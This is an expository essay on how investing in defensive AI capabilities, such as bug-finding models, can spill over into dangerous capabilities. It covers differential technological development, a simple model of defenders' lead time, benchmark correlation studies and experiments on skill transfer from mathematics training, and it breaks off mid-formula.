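# Capability Spillover as a Limit on Differential Technological Development

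## What is differential technological development, and why is spillover a problem for it?

Differential technological development is a strategy for lowering the risks of new technology by influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Its supporters want protective technologies, such as vaccines, to come before the dangers they protect against, such as engineered pathogens. In artificial intelligence (AI), the strategy usually means funding defensive capabilities, which are AI skills that people promote because they help to prevent, detect or withstand harm. The same money may also cause capability spillover, which is unwanted progress in dangerous capabilities. These are skills whose spread or early arrival raises the risk of large-scale harm, such as the ability to automate AI research.

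Suppose a company trains an AI model to find bugs in widely used software so that the software's maintainers can fix them. The model may also get better at writing attacks on the same software, or at the programming needed to build the next model. The company has then brought forward some of the danger along with the defence, and may hardly have changed which arrives first.

### Where the idea comes from

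The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop everyone from developing it, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, and where the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots, a danger much discussed at the time, could be terminal. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and possibly in what order, so he recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this meant deploying defences before many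 independent powers acquired offensive capabilities. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Bostrom wrote that developments that help offence and defence equally are "neutral from a security perspective", unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them, in which case he counted them as an advantage. A bug-finding model with complete spillover, meaning that it helped attackers exactly as much as maintainers, would be neutral in this sense, however good its developers' intentions.

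He also listed superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting, which is more surprising to a present-day reader. He thought it would help with many other dangers and shorten the time between the first dangerous nanobots and adequate defences against them. The researcher Michael Nielsen objects in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped the builders of nanobots more than the defenders. He suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as protective, and wonders how far such classifications reflect whichever danger people are worrying about in public.

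Bostrom returned to the strategy in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Anders Sandberg's 2024 book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Bostrom used it to explore how the timing of advanced AI relative to other technologies affects the risks. The strategy is based on Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. If the conjecture is right, there is little hope of preventing a dangerous technology for good, but the order in which technologies arrive still matters a great deal. Sandberg gives the example of vaccination. He sees no strong reason why it had to come after long sea voyages, and if it had come first, it would have prevented massive epidemics in the New World.

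In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. They distinguish technologies that reduce the risks of another technology, which can be either safety or defensive technologies, from low-risk substitutes for it. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Permissive action links, for example, are locks that have guarded nuclear weapons against unauthorised use since the 1960s. Defensive technologies reduce the harm a risky technology can do without modifying it, as a vaccine does with a pathogen. Substitutes deliver the same benefits with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

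Spillover is more of a problem for defences than for substitutes, because building a defence usually requires studying the danger. The developers of a bug finder, for example, must teach it to recognise exploitable bugs. By contrast, an engineer can improve solar panels without learning anything new about burning coal.

Sandbrink and colleagues say the strategy is useful in practice only if people can anticipate or identify what a technology will do and can change its timing relative to others. They find that both are sometimes possible. In the revised abstract, they describe the approach as one lens among others and say it cannot replace broader governance. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2024 under another title, *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

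Even experts can fail to foresee how research will be used. Sandberg recounts that Soviet military censors of the 1960s saw no objection to publishing Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar. American engineers translated his book and drew on it for the stealth bomber. Nielsen asks whether "defensive" is a well-defined label. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield looked defensive, but many analysts thought it would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Spillover is a separate problem, because even if everyone agreed that finding bugs for maintainers is defensive, investing in it could still advance other capabilities.

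### Defensive acceleration and differential AI development

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, brought the strategy to a wider audience in late 2023 with his essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He calls his version d/acc, which his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), expands as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration": people should build technologies that shift the balance towards defence without handing more power to central authorities. He rejects a general slowdown because delay does harm and because whoever cheats gets ahead. The objection he found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They told him that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to build all these defences,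 so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work. He conceded that his first essay had offered no specific plan for that, then discussed legal liability and, as a stronger measure, a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The concession matters for spillover because, if investments in defence also advance dangerous capabilities, a strategy that relies only on acceleration cannot compensate by slowing the dangerous work.

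"Differential AI development" is differential technological development applied to capabilities within AI. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) use the term this way in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security*, and concentrate on speeding up beneficial applications. The main essay, Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), argues that when AI is improving quickly, a lead of a few months can determine whether a protective capability arrives before or after the danger it is meant to counter. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that an international project limit the most dangerous capabilities and subsidise the most helpful ones, such as forecasting and policy analysis. It identifies automated AI research as the most worrying capability. This means AI systems doing the machine-learning research, engineering and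 chip design by which people now improve AI. Once AI can do all of this, the note argues, progress probably becomes extremely fast, and institutions have little time to respond to anything that follows.

### The premise of separability

Supporters of all these proposals assume, but seldom state, that people can advance defensive and dangerous capabilities separately. Speeding up one technology changes its timing relative to another only if the other doesn't speed up by the same amount. If funding a bug finder makes both it and attackers' tools arrive a month sooner, the gap between them stays the same.

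The premise nearly holds in the standard examples. Cheaper solar panels do not make coal plants dirtier, and seat belts do not make cars faster. Sandberg, who is sympathetic to the strategy, says it is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good and bad. Current AI is among the most general technologies.

Across the fields he surveys, Buterin finds that the tools that help people survive are closely related to the tools that help them thrive. He presents this as good news, but it is also evidence that defensive technologies are not easy to separate from others. Cheap medical imaging, for instance, can help to treat microclots and cancers and can also serve brain-computer interfaces. Nielsen uses these interfaces as one of his examples of a contested technology, because they might strengthen human thinking but might also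 let governments or companies dominate individuals. The overlap that gives a defensive investment wider benefits can therefore also cause it to advance contested technologies.

### How a language model learns to find bugs

Separation is harder here than with seat belts because of how developers build AI models. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the model predict what comes next in an immense quantity of text and adjust the weights slightly after each error. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. The same weights hold what the model has learned about programming, chemistry and English poetry.

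Developers then refine the base model, partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks each answer, and training strengthens whatever tendencies led to correct ones. The method suits mathematics and coding, where answers can be checked automatically. Because no human has to grade the attempts, the model can practise on an enormous number of them. To train a bug finder, a developer might give the model a program with a known flaw and reward it for finding an input that crashes the program and for writing a repair that makes the same input harmless. This trains the model to break software as well as to repair it.

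Proof assistants, such as Lean, are programs that mechanically check whether each step of a proof is valid, so they can grade a model's work in mathematics. The model writes a proof in the assistant's formal language and is rewarded if the assistant accepts it. Such proofs can also be about software. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program or device meets a written specification, which is why people who want secure systems are interested in machines that prove theorems.

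All of this training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other work, so a model that gets better at tracing how data moves through an unfamiliar program may also become a better programmer in general. Experiments would have to show how much it improves elsewhere, and the improvement could be very small. An investment can also produce things besides new weights. The essay on AI tools includes curated data, automatic scoring schemes, supporting software and better user interfaces among the ways to speed up a useful application. A new scoring scheme for difficult programming tasks is useful to every company that trains models, while a form that helps volunteer maintainers read bug reports is of little use to anyone else. The separability premise can therefore hold for one part of a defensive project and fail for another.

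Concern about spillover is now part of mainstream AI policy. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review with an advisory panel of nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developing AI for defence "may simultaneously accelerate offensive capabilities" and may unpredictably shift the offence-defence balance, the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. For example, software that detects vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors find and exploit them. They add that broad restrictions could slow the spread of defensive tools. Their warning is a good reason to look for spillover in any particular project, but they do not estimate the size of the effect, and they say that evidence on how offensive and defensive capabilities interact remains limited.

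### Misuse, spillover and shorter timelines

That example can cover three different harms, and discussions of defensive AI often run them together.

The most familiar case is misuse of a finished tool. An intruder might get hold of the maintainers' bug finder and use it on systems whose owners have not yet installed the repairs. The intruder would be using the capability the tool's developers meant to build, without advancing it. How much harm this does depends on who has access to the tool and how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems act.

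Spillover into another capability happens earlier, during development, and does not require theft. The training that taught the model to find bugs may also have taught it to chain several of them into a working attack, or to debug the code that trains AI models. This can happen while the model is on the company's own servers and only trusted employees use it. Strict access rules would limit who could exploit the new skill, but the company would still be better able to automate its own research.

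The remaining harm is "shorter timelines", meaning that very powerful AI arrives sooner. The bug finder might contribute by impressing investors, who then put more money into AI of every sort. This could happen even if the bug finder's training improved no other skill. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt discuss this worry. To them, some applications, such as automated negotiation, seem peripheral to AI progress. Hype about such tools may shorten timelines a little, but the talented people who build them are not working on other areas of AI, which lengthens timelines a little. They expect the net effect to be very small. Other applications could matter more, because automating research in one field may help to automate it in another. For those, they would weigh the lost time against the benefit of having the application sooner.

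Spillover partly overlaps with other problems, such as shorter timelines and misuse. Spillover into automated AI research would itself shorten timelines, so anyone adding up a project's harms has to avoid counting the same lost time twice. Forethought's note on international projects raises another mixed case, in which third parties might take a model with only permitted capabilities and train it further to give it prohibited ones. That is misuse, but how easy it is depends partly on how much of the prohibited skill the model already learned in its original training.

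The distinction still matters because evidence of one of these harms is little evidence of the others. A police report of criminals using a bug finder shows misuse, but not whether building the tool improved anything besides bug-finding. If a test finds that practice at repairing software makes a model better at attacking it, that shows spillover, even if no criminal ever uses the model. Neither result shows whether the investment changed when models gained these skills. Companies already train their models to write and debug code for commercial reasons, and might have reached the same skills at nearly the same time without the investment.

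## When does spillover cancel the benefit of a defensive investment?

A defensive investment can cause some spillover and still help defenders. If it brings a defence forward by six months and a danger forward by one, the defence gains five months on the danger. But people also use the time before a danger arrives to prepare in other ways, and they lose a month of that time. The small model below separates these two effects, using illustrative numbers.

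### A model of the defenders' lead

Suppose a company will finish a bug finder for hospital software in month 12. Hospitals then need nine months to test and install the repairs, so the defence is in use in month 21. These nine months are the deployment lag, the time between a defence becoming available and coming into use where people need it. In month 24, attackers will have an AI model that can break into unrepaired systems. The defenders' lead, the time between the defence coming into use and the danger arriving, is three months.

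A foundation now pays for more engineers, and the tool is ready *a* months sooner. The spillover ratio, *s*, is the number of months by which the danger comes forward for each month by which the defence does. The danger therefore arrives *s* × *a* months sooner, and the lead becomes:

new lead = old lead + *a*(1 − *s*)

If *a* is six months, the results are as follows.

| Case | Defence in use | Danger arrives | Lead |
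|---|---|---|---|
| No investment | Month 21 | Month 24 | 3 months |
| *s* = 0 | Month 15 | Month 24 | 9 months |
| *s* = 0.5 | Month 15 | Month 21 | 6 months |
| *s* = 1 | Month 15 | Month 18 | 3 months |
| *s* = 1.5 | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |

At a ratio of 1, the hospitals finish installing the repairs six months earlier, but the attacks also become possible six months earlier, so the lead doesn't change. Above 1, the investment shortens the lead, and at 1.5 the hospitals finish just as the attacks become possible.

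The formula assumes that hospitals install the repairs six months sooner if the tool is ready six months sooner. But hospitals may update their systems only once a year. If the next update is in month 21 regardless, the foundation's money protects nobody any earlier, while the spillover still brings the danger forward. With *s* at 0.5, the danger moves forward by only half as much as the tool, but it now arrives in month 21, when the repairs are installed, so the whole lead is gone.

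The benefit also depends on the starting position. If hospitals needed 15 months to install the repairs, the defence would come into use in month 27, three months too late. An investment with *a* = 8 and *s* = 0.5 would move the defence to month 19 and the danger to month 20, so the defence would arrive a month before the danger. Forethought's case for small speed-ups relies heavily on situations like this one. Where defenders already have a comfortable lead, the same four-month gain may be worth much less.

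### What the lost time is worth

A longer lead for one defence does not show whether the investment was a good idea. In the earlier example with a three-month lead, the investment with *s* at 0.5 doubles the lead to six months, but it also brings the danger forward from month 24 to month 21. Everyone therefore has three months less for all other preparation. Hospitals have less time to practise working without computers, and other companies have less time to finish defences against attacks that this bug finder cannot prevent.

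The forum post *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* (MichaelA, 2021) distinguishes three reasons for wanting a technology to arrive later. It might be better for the technology to come after some other development, to come gradually, or to come further in the future. In the model, the lead measures ordering and total preparation time measures distance. The model leaves out gradualness because it assumes the danger arrives all at once, whereas attack skills usually improve in steps that give some warning.

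If the danger arrives a month earlier, we lose a month of lead and a month of other preparation. Let *c* be this total loss divided by the benefit of having the defence a month sooner. Leaving aside its price, the investment is worthwhile if the spillover ratio *s* is less than 1/*c*. For someone who cares only about the lead, *c* is 1, so any ratio below 1 is acceptable. If a month of other preparation is worth as much as a month of lead, *c* is 2, and the investment with *s* at 0.5 only breaks even. If other preparation is worth nine times as much as lead, *c* is 10, and the ratio must be below 0.1.

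Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt weigh earlier access to an application against the time lost to shorter timelines, without putting numbers on either. They think some applications will probably be worth the lost time, however bad one thinks shorter timelines are. They also expect the balance to shift toward earlier access, because going without a useful application becomes a greater loss as AI applications account for more of what matters in the world.

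People disagree widely about the value of *c*, largely because they disagree about what the lost time would have been used for. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to set *c* very high in *A note about differential technological development*. He imagines that aligning a human-level AI (making it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend) takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If human-level AI is 26 years away, a project that brings it two years closer is fatal, even if it completes all the divisible work, because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces. The numbers are deliberately simple, and few people now plan on 26 years, but the point also holds on shorter timescales. The hospitals'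 nine months of testing and installation may be just as hard to shorten.

One reader replies in the comments on the note that almost everything people do affects timelines a little, and that other effects are often larger, such as changes in the attitudes of those who will build advanced AI. Another view is that losing early months matters less than losing late ones. A commenter on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a 2023 post by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later, because some things, such as building up computing power, take time regardless. A year's acceleration today might bring the end point forward by only half a year. If later years are twice as useful for safety work, regaining half a year later offsets losing a year now. This argument is most persuasive for work that requires access to the dangerous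 systems, such as testing a model's behaviour. It is much less persuasive for the hospitals, which could start replacing old equipment today.

### How much would have happened anyway?

Both quantities in the model, *a* and *s* × *a*, measure counterfactual acceleration, the part of a speed-up that would not have happened without the investment. If a foundation pays for a bug finder that is released in month 6, and a company would have released an equally good one in month 7 anyway, the foundation has gained one month.

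Forethought finds it hard to imagine bringing an important AI application forward by decades, since companies tend to build valuable tools soon after they become possible. Extra effort might bring the most obviously profitable tools forward by only weeks or months, but it might bring tools that are in less demand or harder to envisage forward by many months or even years.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt describe how market forces can leave an investment with little effect. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or the new money may only displace commercial work that would have achieved the same thing. Automation may later let anyone repeat the project cheaply. The technology may change so much that the work becomes irrelevant, as happened to older machine-translation tools when deep learning replaced them. A temporary speed-up can still be valuable if it comes at a crucial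 moment or leads to further progress. They suggest looking for applications that markets neglect, and for work that will be slow to automate, such as experiments that have to wait for biological processes.

Swamping makes spillover harmless only if the danger would have arrived at about the same time anyway. Suppose the rival's bug finder, ready in month 7, would have had the same side effects as the foundation's. The danger would have arrived in month 21.5 without the foundation and arrives in month 21 with it. The foundation has brought defence forward by one month and danger forward by half a month, so the ratio is still 0.5, but neither date has changed much. Now suppose the rival would have kept its training data secret, while the foundation publishes its own. Without the foundation, the danger might have arrived in month 23. The foundation has then brought defence forward by one month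 and danger forward by two, a ratio of 2.

A defensive investment is more promising when it relies only on skills that AI companies are already paying heavily to improve. For example, hospitals depend on old devices that no large company wants to support, and a tool to repair them might not appear for years without charitable money. If building the tool takes only programming skills of this kind, funding it may bring the defence much sooner while hardly hastening the danger.

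How close an application is to AI research also affects both the benefit and the spillover. For the applications that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call peripheral, such as automated negotiation, *s* should be close to zero for the danger of automated AI research, so the main question is whether the speed-up is real and worth the money. For applications closer to AI research, such as tools that automate research in another field, *s* could be substantial. These are often also the applications that companies most want to build, so for an outside funder *a* and *s* × *a* may both be small. A small *s* × *a* is not evidence of a good ratio in that case.

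Making a defensive investment more durable can also make its spillover last longer. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour general investments such as high-quality datasets over software built around one particular model, because the datasets remain useful when the models change. That is sensible advice for making a defence last, but a dataset of exploitable bugs also remains useful to whoever trains the next model for attacks.

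Conjecture distrusts the argument that others would have made the same advance anyway. It points out that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one group might have gone unused elsewhere. Also, if every safety researcher assumes that somebody else would soon have made the same advance, their small accelerations add up. Commercial investment has grown greatly since 2023, which weakens the first point. The second still applies to funders, who should estimate the effect of a whole programme as well as of each grant.

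### A rough estimate of the cost

Few people have tried to put numbers on the whole sum. One who did is a commenter under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, who considered AI safety research in general and multiplied three guesses:

- A, the number of safety researchers divided by the number of all AI researchers, is 1–10%.
- B, how much safety researchers speed up AI capabilities compared with what they would achieve by working on them directly, is 10%.
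- C, the harm of advancing capabilities by a month divided by the good of advancing safety research by a month, is 10.

A × B, which corresponds to the spillover ratio, is between 0.001 and 0.01, so a month of progress in safety research brings capabilities forward by less than a third of a day. Multiplying by C, which has the same role as *c* above, puts the harm from spillover at 1–10% of the benefit. The commenter's own figure was nearer 1%, partly because AI progress comes from better hardware and experience with products as well as from research. The commenter also warns that avoiding every topic with spillover would do a lot of harm, since giving up 30% of possible topics would do at least two to four times as much damage as cutting all safety work by 30%.

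The commenter expected the most disagreement over B, reporting that others seemed to put it near 1, or near 10 for good alignment work. With B at 1, the harm from spillover rises to 10–100% of the benefit, and with B at 10, the harm always equals or exceeds the benefit. For defensive capabilities, a B of 10% looks too low, because training a model to find bugs in large programs is partly ordinary work on making models better at programming. If a tenth of all AI researchers worked on such projects, with B at 1 and C still at 10, the harm would equal the benefit. All of these numbers are guesses, and B is the one that experiments could improve most.

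### Measuring capabilities externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) made an early proposal for measuring this problem. It uses "capabilities externalities" to mean gains in general capabilities (accuracy, reasoning and planning on typical tasks) that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. In its example, a researcher wants to improve on model A's score on a safety metric. Models B and C both score better, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable overall. It is less clear that C has made anyone safer, because greater intelligence can help a model avoid mistakes but can also help people misuse it.

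They ask researchers to measure how much a new method improves its safety goal and how much it improves results on tests that track general capabilities. The aim is to raise the "safety-capabilities ratio", preferably without changing general capabilities. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate ordinary image classifiers also detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve detection just by building a better classifier. Some methods, however, improve detection without much change in accuracy. The developers of a bug finder could similarly test a model's general programming and attack skills before and after its defensive training.

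Some safety researchers objected that they needed more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many useful problems did not require them, and that plenty of other people were already advancing capabilities. AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* has since told students to watch for capability externalities.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applied a related idea to existing benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. It examined which safety benchmarks mostly measured general capabilities, since a company could use those benchmarks to present an ordinary improvement in capabilities as progress on safety.

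1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the scores on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its "capabilities score".
3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. This is Spearman's correlation, which is 100% for identical rankings and −100% for reversed ones.

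They reversed some scales so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model. They called any correlation below 40% low. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5%.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
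| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capabilities. The cybersecurity result is the most relevant to defensive AI. Its negative correlation means that more capable models knew more that could help an attacker. Ren and colleagues also found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would correlate with general capabilities. For example, two kinds of tests measured resistance to deliberately difficult or hostile inputs, but their correlations had opposite signs. An older benchmark of tricky language questions had a correlation of 81.5%, while three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts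 designed to defeat a model's safeguards) ranged from −28% to −43%.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of skill. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, and found a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When they used a measure of calibration error alone, the correlation was 20.1%. The Brier score includes a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so it reflects accuracy as well as calibration. An investor who judged a project by the wrong metric could see a large spillover where there was little, or miss a large one.

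The figures come from models from 2024 and earlier, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, and are now mainly of historical interest. Newer models were trained with much more reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics, which could have raised or lowered the correlations.

### Why a correlation does not give the spillover ratio

Even an up-to-date correlation would not measure the effect of an investment, because large models with long training tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose five companies release models of different sizes, and the larger ones are better at both repairing and attacking software. The correlation between the two skills is close to 100%. One company then trains its model further on repairs, and the model's attack skills do not change. The spillover from that training is zero, despite the strong correlation.

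Ren and colleagues' data suggest that training compute is such a common cause. They estimated the computing power used to train 21 of the chat models and compared it with the safety scores. The correlation was 91.6% for QuALITY and −85.7% for the cybersecurity test, close to the correlations with general capabilities. These results suit the study's purpose of finding out what the benchmarks measure, but a funder can't use them to learn what happens when a company adds a particular kind of training to a model of fixed size.

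A weak correlation does not rule out spillover either. If every company had given its models the same repair training, and that training had improved every model's attack skills by the same amount, the rankings would not have changed. Rankings also do not measure the size of an effect, so two skills can be perfectly correlated even if one barely improves.

Later work looks for causal links between capabilities. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) treats benchmark scores as mixtures of a few hidden capabilities and tries to infer which of these influence the others. The study finds it essential to control for the base model, because models with the same base share many strengths whatever their later training. The method is useful because testing these links by experiment requires extensive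 retraining, which is prohibitively expensive. But it depends on the assumption that scores are linear combinations of the hidden capabilities, and finding a causal link between two broad capabilities does not establish the effect of a particular investment.

A direct test would give defensive training to only one of two copies of the same base model, then compare their attack skills. Any difference would be due to that training. Such tests of transfer, meaning improvement on tasks a model did not train on, can measure how much a skill changes in test points, but not in months.

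An argument about compounding gives one way to convert points to months. Conjecture had illustrated its warning with a graph showing a small early advance in AI leading to catastrophe much sooner. Commenters replied that the "small" advance on the graph was worth a third to a half of all the time remaining. If capabilities grow exponentially at rate *k*, multiplying them by a factor *f* brings every later milestone forward by ln(*f*)/*k*, whether the jump comes early or late. Doubling them, for example, brings milestones forward by one doubling time, which is how long the rest of the field would have needed to make the same advance. One commenter acknowledged that the result might differ if growth were faster than exponential, as it might be if AI increasingly improved itself.

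Suppose defensive training raises a model's score on a test of attack skills by four points, and leading models normally gain two points a month. The training then advances the model's attack skills by about two months. If it also brought the defence forward by four months, the spillover ratio would be about 0.5, provided that this company's model determines when the danger arrives. If a rival already has a model three months better at attacks, the training does not make the danger arrive sooner unless the company publishes its training method and the rival adopts it.

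## How does a gain in one AI skill carry over to others?

A gain in one skill can carry over to others inside the same model. It can also spread through published methods, tools, money and people, including to companies that never had access to the model.

### Five channels

A gain in one skill carries over to others most directly within a single model. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model by reinforcement learning only on mathematics problems, and its score on a programming test rose from 29.7% to 40.6%.

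Developers can also reuse training methods and environments, which are the sets of tasks, tools and automatic scoring with which models practise. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a model's several attempts at the same problem with one another. DeepSeek wanted to improve mathematical reasoning, but other researchers now use GRPO for logic puzzles, science questions and proofs about software. Search procedures also spread. In *Goedel-Code-Prover*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one that splits a claim about a program into smaller claims and proves them one at a time. When they applied it to GPT-OSS-120B, a general model from OpenAI, the model's success rate on one set of verification tasks rose from 20.1% to 44.9% without further training.

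A project's results and tools can feed into AI research. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate why some training had helped a model. Claude traced 103 failed attempts back to the step where each went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the original records before using any case as an example. A company with a good bug finder could similarly run it on the code that trains its next model, which would speed up AI research even if the tool's training had improved only its bug-finding.

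Success also attracts investment and talent. Mathematics became a popular stand-in for general reasoning, and by 2025, according to Huan and colleagues, new models were beating the records on mathematics tests nearly every week. People who work on these models can take their experience to other projects, and the chips that companies buy to train them can also train other models.

Finally, rivals benefit from knowing that something can be done. When OpenAI announced its o1 reasoning model in 2024, it published impressive scores but not the training recipe. Other groups soon set out to reproduce the result. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that interest in models that reason at length has grown since then. Similarly, a company that hears of a rival's successful bug finder knows that money spent on building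 its own is less likely to be wasted.

Transfer inside a model is the only one of these channels that researchers have studied much by controlled experiment, because they can train two copies of a model differently and compare the results. They have no similar way to test how o1 affected investment over the last two years.

### The Transferability Index

Most of the experiments start from mathematics. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, after developers had tuned them for reasoning. They used three groups of four benchmarks: mathematics; "other reasoning", which covered programming, science, planning and medical exams; and "non-reasoning" tasks, such as following instructions and recognising made-up facts. To compare models, they defined a Transferability Index:

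1. For each benchmark, subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's and divide by the base model's. A rise from 20% to 30% is a relative gain of 50%.
2. Average these relative gains within each group of benchmarks.
3. Divide the average for other reasoning by the average for mathematics, and multiply by 100. Do the same for non-reasoning tasks.

In symbols, with ΔR for a group's average relative gain:

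TI(other) = 100 × ΔR(other) / ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 50 means that a model's relative improvement on other reasoning tasks was half its relative improvement in mathematics. A negative index means that the model got worse at those tasks as it got better at mathematics.

Some developers had used reinforcement learning, and others had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Of the nine models with supervised fine-tuning in the detailed results, eight improved at other reasoning tasks, but all nine got worse at non-reasoning tasks. All six models with reinforcement learning improved at other reasoning tasks, and five also improved at non-reasoning tasks.

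These models also differed in size, training data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained three copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. Two copies learned by supervised fine-tuning on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One learned from its thinking mode, in which it thinks at length before answering, and the other from its direct mode. The researchers kept only solutions with correct final answers. The third copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer and no solutions to imitate.

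| Test (scores in %) | Base model | Supervised, thinking | Supervised, direct | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
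| HaluEval (recognising made-up facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies trained on the same mathematics problems. The one that imitated the thinking mode became nearly as good at AIME problems as the one trained with reinforcement learning, but it lost 7.8 points at programming, while the other gained 10.9.

The index doesn't show this difference. The study gives an index for other reasoning of 79.6 for the reinforcement learning copy and 68.6 for the thinking-mode copy, but applying the formula to the study's own scores gives about 84 and 86. Both copies' indices depend mostly on the planning test, where the base model scored so low that every copy had a relative gain of more than 500%. Without that test, the index is about 15 for reinforcement learning and about zero for the thinking-mode copy. The direct-mode copy has an index of 741.5, mainly because its gain in mathematics, the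 denominator, was so small. For a funder interested in spillover into programming, the programming scores are more useful than the index.

### Why reinforcement learning might transfer better

Huan and colleagues think the difference comes from how far each method moves a model from its original behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it mostly strengthens things the model already does. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to match another model's wording, including wording that has nothing to do with mathematics.

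They measured this drift with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to each possible next word. On the instruction-following test, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after direct-mode supervised fine-tuning. They also asked the models to write a resignation email. After reinforcement learning, 14 of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the reply differed in rank from the base model's preferences. After supervised fine-tuning, 158 did, including many like "Wait" and "Hmm", which are common in long mathematical solutions but of little use in a resignation email.

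Small drift explains well why the model trained with reinforcement learning lost so little. It doesn't explain why that model got better at programming, since a model with no drift would not have improved at anything.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both gains and losses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B by reinforcement learning on 48,000 problems from the same mathematics collection. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The researchers compared Qwen's solutions before and after training and found that the training had changed which strategies the model tended to use. For one programming question, the base model used three strategies across 16 attempts. After the mathematics training, all 16 attempts used binary search, which finds an item in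 a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search.

Their mathematical model of this process assumes that a solver first picks a strategy *z* and then carries it out. After training, the probability of picking *z* on a new problem is proportional to:

*p*(*z*) × ∏ᵢ [*q*ᵢ(*z*) / *p*ᵢ(*z*)]^*c*ᵢ

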